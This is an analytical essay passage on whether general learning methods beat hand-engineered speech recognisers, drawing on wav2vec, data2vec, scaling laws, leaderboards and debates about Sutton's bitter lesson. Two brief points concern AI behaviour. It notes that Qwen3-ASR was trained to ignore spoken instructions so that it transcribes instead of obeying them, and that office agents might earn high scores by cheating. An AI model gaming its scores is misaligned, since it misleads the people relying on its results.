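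The untranscribed speech was just as necessary. *More Speaking or More Speakers?* (2022) reports results for wav2vec networks trained on only 108 untranscribed hours and ten transcribed ones. The smaller version had error rates of 26% to 28% on clean recordings, compared with 11% after 960 untranscribed hours and without a language model. The error rate was lowest when the ten transcribed hours came from 251 speakers instead of 24. A self-training method did much better with the same small amount of data, at 13% to 17%, so self-supervised learning is not always the best choice when recordings are scarce as well as transcripts.

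Better methods have also reduced the amount of data needed. With ten minutes of transcribed speech, 960 hours of untranscribed speech and an n-gram language model, *data2vec* (2022) achieved a word error rate of 12.3% on LibriSpeech's "other" set, compared with 15.6% for the smaller version of wav2vec 2.0.

### Languages with few recordings

Most of the world's 7,000 or so languages lack the plentiful text and audiobooks available in English. Meta's Omnilingual ASR is the largest test so far of whether a general learner can learn a new language without new engineering. Its largest encoder has about 6.5 billion parameters and is trained with the same self-supervised method as wav2vec 2.0. The recognisers output written characters, so nobody has to compile a phoneme list or pronunciation dictionary for each language.

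Keren and colleagues measure the character error rate, which counts wrong letters instead of wrong words and is usually lower than the WER. Their best recogniser averaged 3.1% for 249 languages with more than 50 hours of transcribed speech. For 546 languages with less than 10 hours, the average was 18.0%, and only 195 of them had a rate below 10%. At an 18% rate, 63% of five-letter words would contain at least one error if the errors fell at random. Errors tend to cluster, so the true share is probably lower, but most of these transcripts would still need a lot of correction.

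The team also trained a version that receives a few transcribed recordings as examples before it transcribes a new one. To test it, they removed 32 languages from the transcribed training data. With ten examples, its character error rate in those languages averaged 14.4%, compared with 26.3% for a CTC network without examples. In German, one of the 32, the CTC network transcribed "was kommt als nächstes" ("what comes next") as "vas comt als nekstes". The version with examples had learned enough German spelling from a handful of sentences to write the phrase correctly.

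Adding a new language still takes skilled work, but that work requires knowledge of the language rather than of speech recognition. For 348 languages, the team paid for new recordings, usually aiming for an hour from each of ten speakers. Some speakers could not easily type their language, so typists worked beside them or copied handwritten notes later. Inspectors then checked for missing speech, background voices and transcripts that did not match the audio.

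### What doubling the data buys

Researchers often describe the effect of scale with a power law. Chen, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *OWLS*, use the form

$$\text{WER}(x) = \beta\, x^{\alpha}$$

where x is the number of parameters or the amount of computing, and β and α come from fitting the curve to measured results. Each doubling of x multiplies the WER by 2<sup>α</sup>. The error rate therefore falls by a constant percentage, not by a constant number of points as in Moore's graphs, and never reaches zero.

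To fit the curves, the team trained models with 0.25 billion to 18 billion parameters on public recordings in 150 languages. Within each language, the law described the effect of model size on errors very well. On six collections of English speech, the average word error rate fell from 12.1% to 6.3% as the models grew from 0.25 billion to 9 billion parameters. This implies an exponent α of about −0.18, so each doubling of model size removes about 12% of the errors, and halving the error rate takes five to six doublings.

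Chen and colleagues could not find one law relating the amount of speech to error rates across languages. The hours available in a language explained only about half of the variation in error rates. Spelling accounts for some of the rest, since Spanish and Italian often had lower error rates with less data than English and French. Other results give a rough estimate of the effect of doubling the data. Lamel's news recognisers made about 7% fewer errors with each doubling between 33 and 123 hours. Without a language model, wav2vec 2.0 made about 13% fewer with each doubling between 10 and 100 hours of transcripts.

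Adding more of the same kind of speech soon stops improving recognition. Chen and colleagues increased the training data for a one-billion-parameter model from 22,500 to 180,000 hours, all drawn from the same mixture, and recognition of Korean, Polish and Dutch barely improved. Adding another 180,000 hours from YouTube improved all three a great deal. The team attributes this to the greater variety of the data. But the YouTube recordings also raised the amount of Korean from 1,000 to nearly 12,000 hours, so quantity may explain part of the gain for that language.

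As models grow, they seem to learn more about writing than about sound. The team scored Chinese and Japanese transcripts normally, then again after converting the characters to a single script so that only pronunciation counted. Small models already did well on pronunciation, and larger ones mainly got better at choosing the right characters, which the pipeline had handled with a dictionary and a language model. For Mandarin as written in Taiwan, the ordinary character error rate fell from 50.2% with the smallest model to 18.7% with the largest.

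### Learning from sound alone

Even wav2vec 2.0 eventually needs some text, unlike infants. The Zero Resource Speech Challenges, a series of research competitions that began in 2015, are for systems that learn from recordings without any text. The organisers test whether a system can distinguish syllables that differ in one phoneme or, in later rounds, whether it rates real words as more likely than invented ones. Many of the systems learn from audiobooks, which are far cleaner than what a child hears at home.

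Marvin Lavechin and colleagues trained a simple prediction algorithm on audiobooks and on recordings from devices that children wore during the day. When trained on audiobooks, the algorithm became better at telling apart the sounds of its training language than those of a foreign one, as infants do. It achieved this with the children's recordings only after the researchers modified it to focus on speech and ignore differences in speaker, pitch and room. The general method therefore needed some built-in help, but not a list of phonemes.

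### Machine search and researcher-years

Training the larger wav2vec 2.0 network on 53,200 hours of audio took 128 graphics processors 5.2 days, or about 16,000 processor-hours. If a processor costs $2 an hour to rent, that is $32,000, less than many researchers earn in a year. During training, gradient descent adjusted the network's 317 million parameters 600,000 times. Evidently there is a series of small improvements for gradient descent to follow, and computers can complete it in days.

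The pipeline took about forty years. If 200 people worked on it full time, which is a guess, they spent 8,000 researcher-years. That figure and the 16,000 hours do not cover the same things, although the gap between them seems to count heavily against the claim that a general learner must repeat the work of the engineers. The 16,000 hours cover one successful run. They leave out the wav2vec team's comparison of a dozen ways of hiding the sound, and the decades of earlier research on neural networks that the team relied on. Some of that research had nothing to do with speech, so it is unclear how much of it to count towards the recogniser.

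Recordings are also hard to price. Reading 53,200 hours of books aloud would take one person 27 years of full-time work. Volunteers read them for listeners, without payment, and the network's builders got the recordings free. The price of computing keeps falling while salaries do not, so a comparison in money would have favoured human engineers in 1990 but favours machine search now. It is also unclear how to divide a cost that many projects share. Meta can use one encoder for 1,600 languages, whereas a pipeline's builders would have needed a separate dictionary for almost every one.

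## How general are the learners that won?

An encoder that serves 1,600 languages is still only a speech encoder. The test suggested earlier was how much of a system could be reused for another task, such as labelling photographs. If only gradient descent can be reused and engineers have to redesign everything else, then the pipeline lost to a newer specialised design, and its defeat is weaker evidence for general learning.

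### What people still choose

Most leading recognisers have no pronunciation dictionary or phoneme list, but engineers still make many decisions with speech in mind.

| Choice | What it assumes | Use outside speech |
|---|---|---|
| Log-mel input | Frequencies matter roughly as they do to human ears | Other sounds, but not photographs or text |
| Convolution in Conformer encoders | A short pattern means much the same wherever it occurs | Standard in image recognition |
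| Forward-only alignment (CTC, transducers) | Letters come in the order of their sounds | Handwriting, but not photographs |
| SpecAugment | The words are still recognisable when some frequencies or moments are missing | Hiding parts of a photograph works similarly |
| Filtering of training transcripts | Transcripts on which recognisers agree are probably right | The idea carries over, but the recognisers don't |
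| Tuned settings | Values that worked in one trial will work in the next | Engineers have to repeat much of the tuning |

The log-mel input is the most specialised item, but the experiments with raw sound showed that recognisers lose little without it. Convolution and forward-only alignment make weaker assumptions, and both are common. Srivastav and colleagues counted the designs of the open models on the Open ASR Leaderboard in March 2026. Of the 78 entries, which include some models twice, 28 had a Conformer-type encoder and 34 had a CTC or transducer decoder, which can't move backwards through the sound.

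Much of the human judgement now goes into the data. According to *Qwen-Audio-3.1-ASR Technical Report*, Alibaba's engineers trained their system in six stages. To prepare transcripts for the encoder, they ran a speech detector, transcribed the detected speech with several older recognisers, and converted spoken forms such as numbers into normal writing. For a later stage, they collected about a million hours of better material and balanced the languages and Chinese dialects. They then transcribed the speech again with another recogniser and removed every recording where the WER between the two transcripts was above 30%. None of these steps requires phonetics, but someone had to choose the 30% limit and the balance of languages.

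Even after training, a network's accuracy depends on how it is run. Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Text AI Model & Provider Leaderboard*, which tests commercial services, lists Whisper Large v3 at three hosting companies, with WERs of 4.1%, 4.5% and 10.1%. The companies run the same model, so the difference presumably comes from details such as how they divide long recordings.

### Has the engineering only moved?

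The roboticist Rodney Brooks thinks this remaining work undermines Sutton's essay. In *A Better Lesson* (2019), he argues that people still put their ingenuity into AI systems, but have moved it from the program into the design of the network, the training procedure and the training set. His main example is convolution in image recognition, which builds in the fact that an object can appear anywhere in a picture. A network could learn this from examples, but he expects that training would then take vastly more computation.

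Brooks also describes a network for self-driving cars that mistook a stop sign with pieces of tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign. People don't make this mistake, because they know stop signs are red and can recognise red in different light. The network's builders could collect more pictures until it learned the same thing. But Brooks says that choosing and labelling those pictures builds in knowledge just as much as writing a program to correct the colours would. He wants to compare methods by the total resources they use, including human work, computing and electricity.

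Speech recognition gives Brooks a good deal of support. Some of the Conformer's accuracy, for example, comes from assumptions about time that people built into it. People also diagnosed the faults and designed the training that taught recognisers to spell street names and to output no text when nobody was speaking. Brooks worried that only very large companies could afford this kind of AI, and every system in the top ten of the Open ASR Leaderboard in March 2026 came from a company. University groups can still compete on LibriSpeech, where 960 hours of speech are enough.

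The best reply is that Brooks counts all human effort, while the argument about general learning concerns the effort engineers must repeat for each task. Speech engineers took convolution and the Conformer's method for relative distances nearly ready-made from other fields. An English pronunciation dictionary, however, is no use for labelling photographs or recognising Turkish speech. Brooks may be right about the total effort behind a single recogniser, but when an invention serves a hundred tasks, the effort per task is small.

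A reader commenting on Brooks's post suggested that good built-in knowledge rules out wrong solutions without ruling out right ones. CTC meets this standard for ordinary transcription because it assumes that words appear in the same order as the sounds, which is always true of a correct transcript. The old front end discarded pitch, which removed information needed to distinguish words in Chinese.

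In a blog post, Peike Li expects the remaining human input to shrink, because each layer eventually absorbs the one below it. Li says that people still design network architectures, but that learned representations have already replaced hand-made features. That is not quite true of speech yet, since most recognisers still start from a hand-made spectrogram. Li also cites the AI researcher Shimon Whiteson, who pointed out in 2019 that people invented attention and reinforcement learning too. It is therefore misleading to describe the success of such methods as a defeat for human knowledge.

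Michael Nielsen, in notes on Sutton's essay, objects mainly to the word "ultimately". Sutton says that general methods ultimately win, but doesn't say whether that means in five years or a hundred. Nielsen's example is Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. It examined up to 200 million positions per second, but also judged them by about 8,000 features, many of them from expert knowledge of chess. Twenty years later, AlphaZero learned chess from the rules alone. Nielsen guesses that AlphaZero's method would have lost badly to Deep Blue on the computers of 1997.

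Speech followed a similar course. In 2014, end-to-end networks were still well behind the best hybrid systems. An engineer with a product to release that year would have done better to ignore Sutton's principle, even though it had proved right by 2020.

### One training method for speech, images and text

*data2vec* was mainly an attempt to find one self-supervised method for speech, text and images. wav2vec 2.0 had to learn a set of codes for sounds, and language models predict words from a fixed list. Photographs have no ready-made targets of either kind. data2vec instead trains a network to predict its own internal vectors.

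The method uses two copies of a transformer, called the teacher and the student. The teacher receives the whole input. The student receives the same input with parts hidden, and has to predict the teacher's vectors at the hidden positions. For speech, the loss is essentially the squared difference:

$$L = \sum_{t \text{ hidden}} \left\lVert f_t(\tilde{x}) - y_t \right\rVert^2$$

Here x̃ is the input with parts hidden, f<sub>t</sub> is the student's prediction for position t, and y<sub>t</sub> is the average of the vectors in the teacher's top layers at that position. Gradient descent adjusts only the student's parameters θ. The teacher's parameters Δ follow slowly:

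$$\Delta \leftarrow \tau \Delta + (1 - \tau)\,\theta$$

With τ = 0.999, each step moves the teacher one thousandth of the way towards the student. Each target depends on the whole input, so the student must learn how the parts of a recording, a picture or a sentence fit together to predict it well. The method doesn't need a list of sounds, objects or words.

In speech, images and text, the method roughly matched or beat the leading self-supervised methods designed for each area. This is good evidence that the training objective is general. But Meta's researchers trained a separate network for each kind of data, and each had its own front end. The speech network began with convolutions over raw audio samples, the image network with squares of 16 by 16 pixels, and the text network with pieces of words. The researchers also hid about half of each recording, 60% of each picture and only 15% of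 each text.

Self-supervised training has not produced the best English recognisers either. Srivastav and colleagues counted 15 self-supervised encoders, the group that includes data2vec, among 78 entries, and the best of them ranked 53rd, with an average WER of 8.1%. That was Meta's system for more than 1,600 languages, and covering so many may have reduced its accuracy in English. In a separate ranking for German, French, Italian, Spanish and Portuguese, its average WER of 4.4% was better than Whisper Large v3's 4.8%.

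Alibaba's engineers copied layers from a text model into the encoder of Qwen-Audio-3.1-ASR. This went further than data2vec because it reused learned parameters as well as a training method. The engineers separately initialised the part that takes in the sound, and in the version for finished recordings they had to extend attention to later as well as earlier parts of the input.

### The rewired ferrets

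Cannell's hypothesis that the brain is mostly a general learner rests partly on a similar experiment, in which Mriganka Sur's group at MIT operated on newborn ferrets. They removed the normal input to the part of the thalamus that relays sound to the cortex, and damaged some of the usual targets of nerve fibres from the eye. Some of those fibres grew into the sound relay instead, and the relay passed their signals to the auditory cortex.

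In 2000 Sharma, Sur and colleagues reported that cells in the rewired auditory cortex responded to lines at particular angles. Cells that responded to the same angle formed groups, as they do in normal visual cortex. Individual cells were about as selective as normal ones, but their arrangement was less orderly.

The researchers also tested whether the ferrets could use these signals. The ferrets had learned to respond differently to lights and sounds. When the researchers showed lights in a part of the visual field connected to the brain only through the rewired pathway, the ferrets responded as though they had seen them. They could also tell striped patterns apart, although the stripes had to be coarser than with the normal visual pathway.

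A critic who discussed such experiments with Cannell in 2015 pointed out that rewired regions never work as well as the original ones, and suspected that the brain might be passing the signals on to its normal visual areas. Cannell replied that electrodes had recorded visual responses in the auditory cortex itself. These recordings show that the auditory cortex processes visual signals, but not that it does all the processing.

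Other facts are harder to explain if the cortex starts out as uniform learning material. The same functions appear in much the same places in different people, and even in different species. Some people with damage to one area never regain the ability to recognise faces. A newborn horse can walk within hours. Cannell explained the consistent locations by where signals arrive, so that the visual cortex becomes visual because it receives signals from the eyes. He also said that many patients relearn lost skills, and that the brainstem contains inborn circuits for movement, which his hypothesis allows.

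Another participant noted that the experiments replace one sense with another, and asked whether anyone had made a motor region process sensory input. Cannell could not name a clear case. The ferret experiments therefore show that one kind of cortex can learn from either eyes or ears, but not that it can learn everything, and they provide little evidence about language.

Even so, the parallel with data2vec is fairly close. In both, one learning method handles sights and sounds, but these first pass through specialised equipment. The ferret's eyes are a product of evolution, and Meta's researchers chose to divide data2vec's images into squares of pixels.

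### General models as recognisers

A more direct test is to give the same recordings to dedicated recognisers and to general models, which also answer questions, write text and often interpret pictures. The table shows Artificial Analysis's results from late November 2026.

| System | Built for | WER | Hours of speech transcribed per hour | Price per 1,000 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba Fun-Realtime-ASR | Transcription | 1.7% | 20 | $2.82 |
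| ElevenLabs Scribe v3 | Transcription | 1.9% | 56 | $3.33 |
| Microsoft MAI-Transcribe-2 | Transcription | 2.0% | 342 | $1.67 |
| Mistral Voxtral Small Transcribe 3 | Transcription | 2.1% | 49 | $4.00 |
| Google Gemini 3.5 Transcribe | Transcription | 2.6% | 103 | $5.00 |
| Google Gemini 3.1 Pro (high setting) | General use | 2.8% | 9 | $18.15 |
| Mistral Voxtral Small | Speech and text | 2.8% | 63 | $4.00 |
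| Google Gemini 2.5 Pro | General use | 2.9% | 14 | $8.69 |
| Alibaba Qwen3.5 Omni Flash | General use | 13.5% | 85 | $1.51 |

In English, the best general models make about 11 more errors per 1,000 words than the best dedicated recogniser. Dedicated recognisers have an even larger advantage in speed and price, as Szabo would have expected. Gemini 3.1 Pro costs nearly eleven times as much as Microsoft's recogniser and is almost forty times slower.

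The test is small but fairly well protected against cheating. Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Text Benchmarking Methodology* describes about eight hours of English audio. Half of the score comes from private recordings of the kind of speech voice assistants receive, which companies can't have trained on. The rest comes from European Parliament speeches and company earnings calls, with corrected transcripts. The list didn't include Google's and OpenAI's newest general models, so the gap may be smaller than it looks.

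The gap was smaller at the start of the year. The Decoder's *ElevenLabs and Google dominate Artificial Analysis updated speech to text benchmark* reports that Gemini 3 Pro came second overall, behind the previous version of Scribe. On the voice-assistant recordings, Gemini's error rate was 1.7% and Scribe's was 1.6%. The article adds that Google had not trained Gemini specifically for transcription.

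General models compare better when a test covers many languages. FLEURS consists of recordings of people reading Wikipedia sentences aloud in a wide range of languages. *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026) gives average error rates on it of 6.6% for Alibaba's general model Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus, 7.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 10.4% for GPT-4o Transcribe, OpenAI's dedicated recogniser. The comparison comes from Alibaba, and GPT-4o Transcribe is no longer among the best dedicated systems. In *Intelligent transcription with Gemini 3.5 Transcribe*, Google reports 5.0% for its own dedicated model, but for a selection of major languages, so this figure is not comparable with the others.

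The five-language ranking on the Open ASR Leaderboard also gave a mixed result in March 2026. The dedicated model Scribe v2 had the lowest word error rate, at 2.7%. Voxtral Small led the open models with 3.7%, just ahead of Cohere's Transcribe with 3.8%. SiliconANGLE (2026) describes Transcribe as built solely for transcription. Transcribe was more accurate than Voxtral Small in English, with an error rate of 5.4% against 6.6%.

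A general model doesn't necessarily get better at recognising speech as it improves at other tasks. *Qwen3.8-Omni* (2026) reports that Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash made large gains in following conversations between several speakers. Yet the model's error rate on FLEURS was 9.3%, compared with 7.2% for the older Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus. The comparison is partly unfair because Alibaba sells Flash as the lighter version, and the older Flash also did much worse than the older Plus.

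### When a general system becomes the specialist

Many of the specialists in these rankings started out as general models. *Qwen3-ASR Technical Report* says that Alibaba first trained the model on 3 trillion tokens (small units of data, such as pieces of words) of speech, pictures and text. Engineers then turned it into a recogniser with a much smaller set of recordings, and a final round of reinforcement learning used about 50,000 utterances. They also trained it to ignore written instructions, because a general model may follow them instead of transcribing. Google's *Gemini 3.5 Transcribe* says that the dedicated model also builds on Gemini's ability to understand audio.

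The claim that specialists always win therefore needs qualifying. Specialisation still improves accuracy, but engineers can add it at the end, to a system that has already learned a great deal from other tasks, whereas builders of the old pipeline specialised every part from the beginning. Some recognisers are also becoming more general. One version of Qwen-Audio-3.1-ASR describes music, finds the moment when a sound occurs and answers questions about recordings.

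A 2022 LessWrong discussion distinguished three types of general intelligence that help to describe these cases. The first applies one method to everything, the second makes new specialised tools when it needs them, and the third has only a fixed set. The second type can be very general even if each of its tools is narrow.

Qwen3-ASR is only a partial example of this second type, because people planned how to turn the general model into a recogniser. Other programs did some of the specialised work, such as writing training transcripts, but they followed a procedure engineers had designed. An AI agent that designed, trained and tested a recogniser by itself would be a much clearer example. If it took days, it would refute the claim that finding the machinery takes decades, even if the finished recogniser contained a dictionary and HMMs. One would still have to check how much the agent had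 copied, because an agent that adjusts a published Conformer recipe depends on all the research behind that recipe.

### How typical is speech?

Judah Goldfeder, Philippe Wyder, Yann LeCun and Ravid Shwartz-Ziv make the most direct recent case for specialisation in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), the source of the biological argument mentioned earlier. They accept Sutton's claim that knowledge of a subject becomes less useful as computing grows, but they distinguish knowing about a task from concentrating on it. Engineers will need to know less and less about proteins to build a program that predicts their shapes, yet the program will still benefit from working only on proteins.

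Speech fits this distinction well. Knowledge of phonetics has lost most of its value, while systems that concentrate on transcription still lead in English. The weakest argument in the paper by Goldfeder and colleagues is its appeal to the "no free lunch" theorem, which says that no learning or optimisation method beats any other when averaged over all possible problems. Most of those problems have no pattern to learn. Speech, photographs and text come from the same world and share some structure, which is presumably why data2vec worked on all three.

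The paper also argues that training on several tasks can make a network worse at each, and that some large models avoid this by sending each input to a different group of parameters. The LLM in Qwen-Audio-3.1-ASR has this design. Goldfeder and colleagues see the design as a form of specialisation inside the model. That is reasonable, but the network learns during training which parameters to use for what. This is closer to a general learner building its own modules than to the old practice of designing each part by hand.

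Speech recognition was an unusually convenient task for general learning. Researchers agreed on an error measure and could train networks to lower it directly. People had already produced huge numbers of transcripts, captions and audiobooks for other reasons. Most recordings have one correct transcript, which any careful listener can check.

In Mansoor and colleagues' test of dictation systems, Zoom and GPT-Live had almost the same word error rate on English dictated in a quiet room, 7.4% and 7.3%. On whispered English, Zoom's was 34.7%, mostly because it left out words, and GPT-Live's was 8.8%. When the researchers also counted errors in capitalisation and punctuation, the systems' error rates on the quiet recordings ranged from 8.8% to 22.8%. The Qwen team says that on several public test sets, the best recognisers now make so few errors that mistakes in the reference transcripts limit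 their scores.

Many other tasks have no such score. *Does the Bitter Lesson Have Limits?* (2025) considers companies that want to train AI agents to do office work. Such a company would first have to define a good result precisely enough that the agent can't get a high score by cheating. It would then have to record the many interactions between people that produced the result, most of which nobody writes down.

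At the other extreme, people understand some tasks well enough to program them without machine learning. Nielsen mentions pocket calculators and operating systems. (A language model can now write such programs, but the result is still ordinary code, so this is the toolmaking kind of generality.) He also quotes Danilo Rezende of DeepMind, who thinks the bitter lesson applies mostly where knowledge is weak or hard to express mathematically. In protein folding and parts of physics, researchers made rapid progress by building known symmetries into their networks. In speech, by contrast, phoneticians know a lot about how neighbouring sounds affect each other, but engineers found most of this knowledge difficult to turn into equations that improved a recogniser.

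Hanson and Yudkowsky's debate about the future of AI, held between 2008 and 2013, provides a wider sample. In 2023 a LessWrong reader reviewed the predictions that events had since tested and asked whose followers would have been less surprised. Yudkowsky did better on Cyc, a huge database of hand-entered facts, which he thought had almost no chance of success but Hanson found promising. What happened to Cyc resembles what happened to the pronunciation dictionary.

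Hanson did better on several other questions. He expected AI designs to become more alike, so that improvements would spread easily between projects. Speech engineers have since adopted transformers, convolution and whole language models from other fields. He also gave more weight to computing power than Yudkowsky, who had estimated that a mind of about human ability could run on a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even 1996. The reader gave Hanson a slight lead overall.

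Hanson expected progress to come from thousands of small improvements, and Yudkowsky from a handful of deep insights. This disagreement, the one most relevant to speech, remained unresolved. Speech recognition advanced in both ways, since CTC and attention were new ideas, but many of the later gains came from modest changes. People who commented on the scoring also disagreed about what Hanson had predicted. One argued that on his view, each skill should have needed its own custom engineering, so deep learning should hardly have worked. If that reading is right, speech recognition is one of the clearest cases against him.
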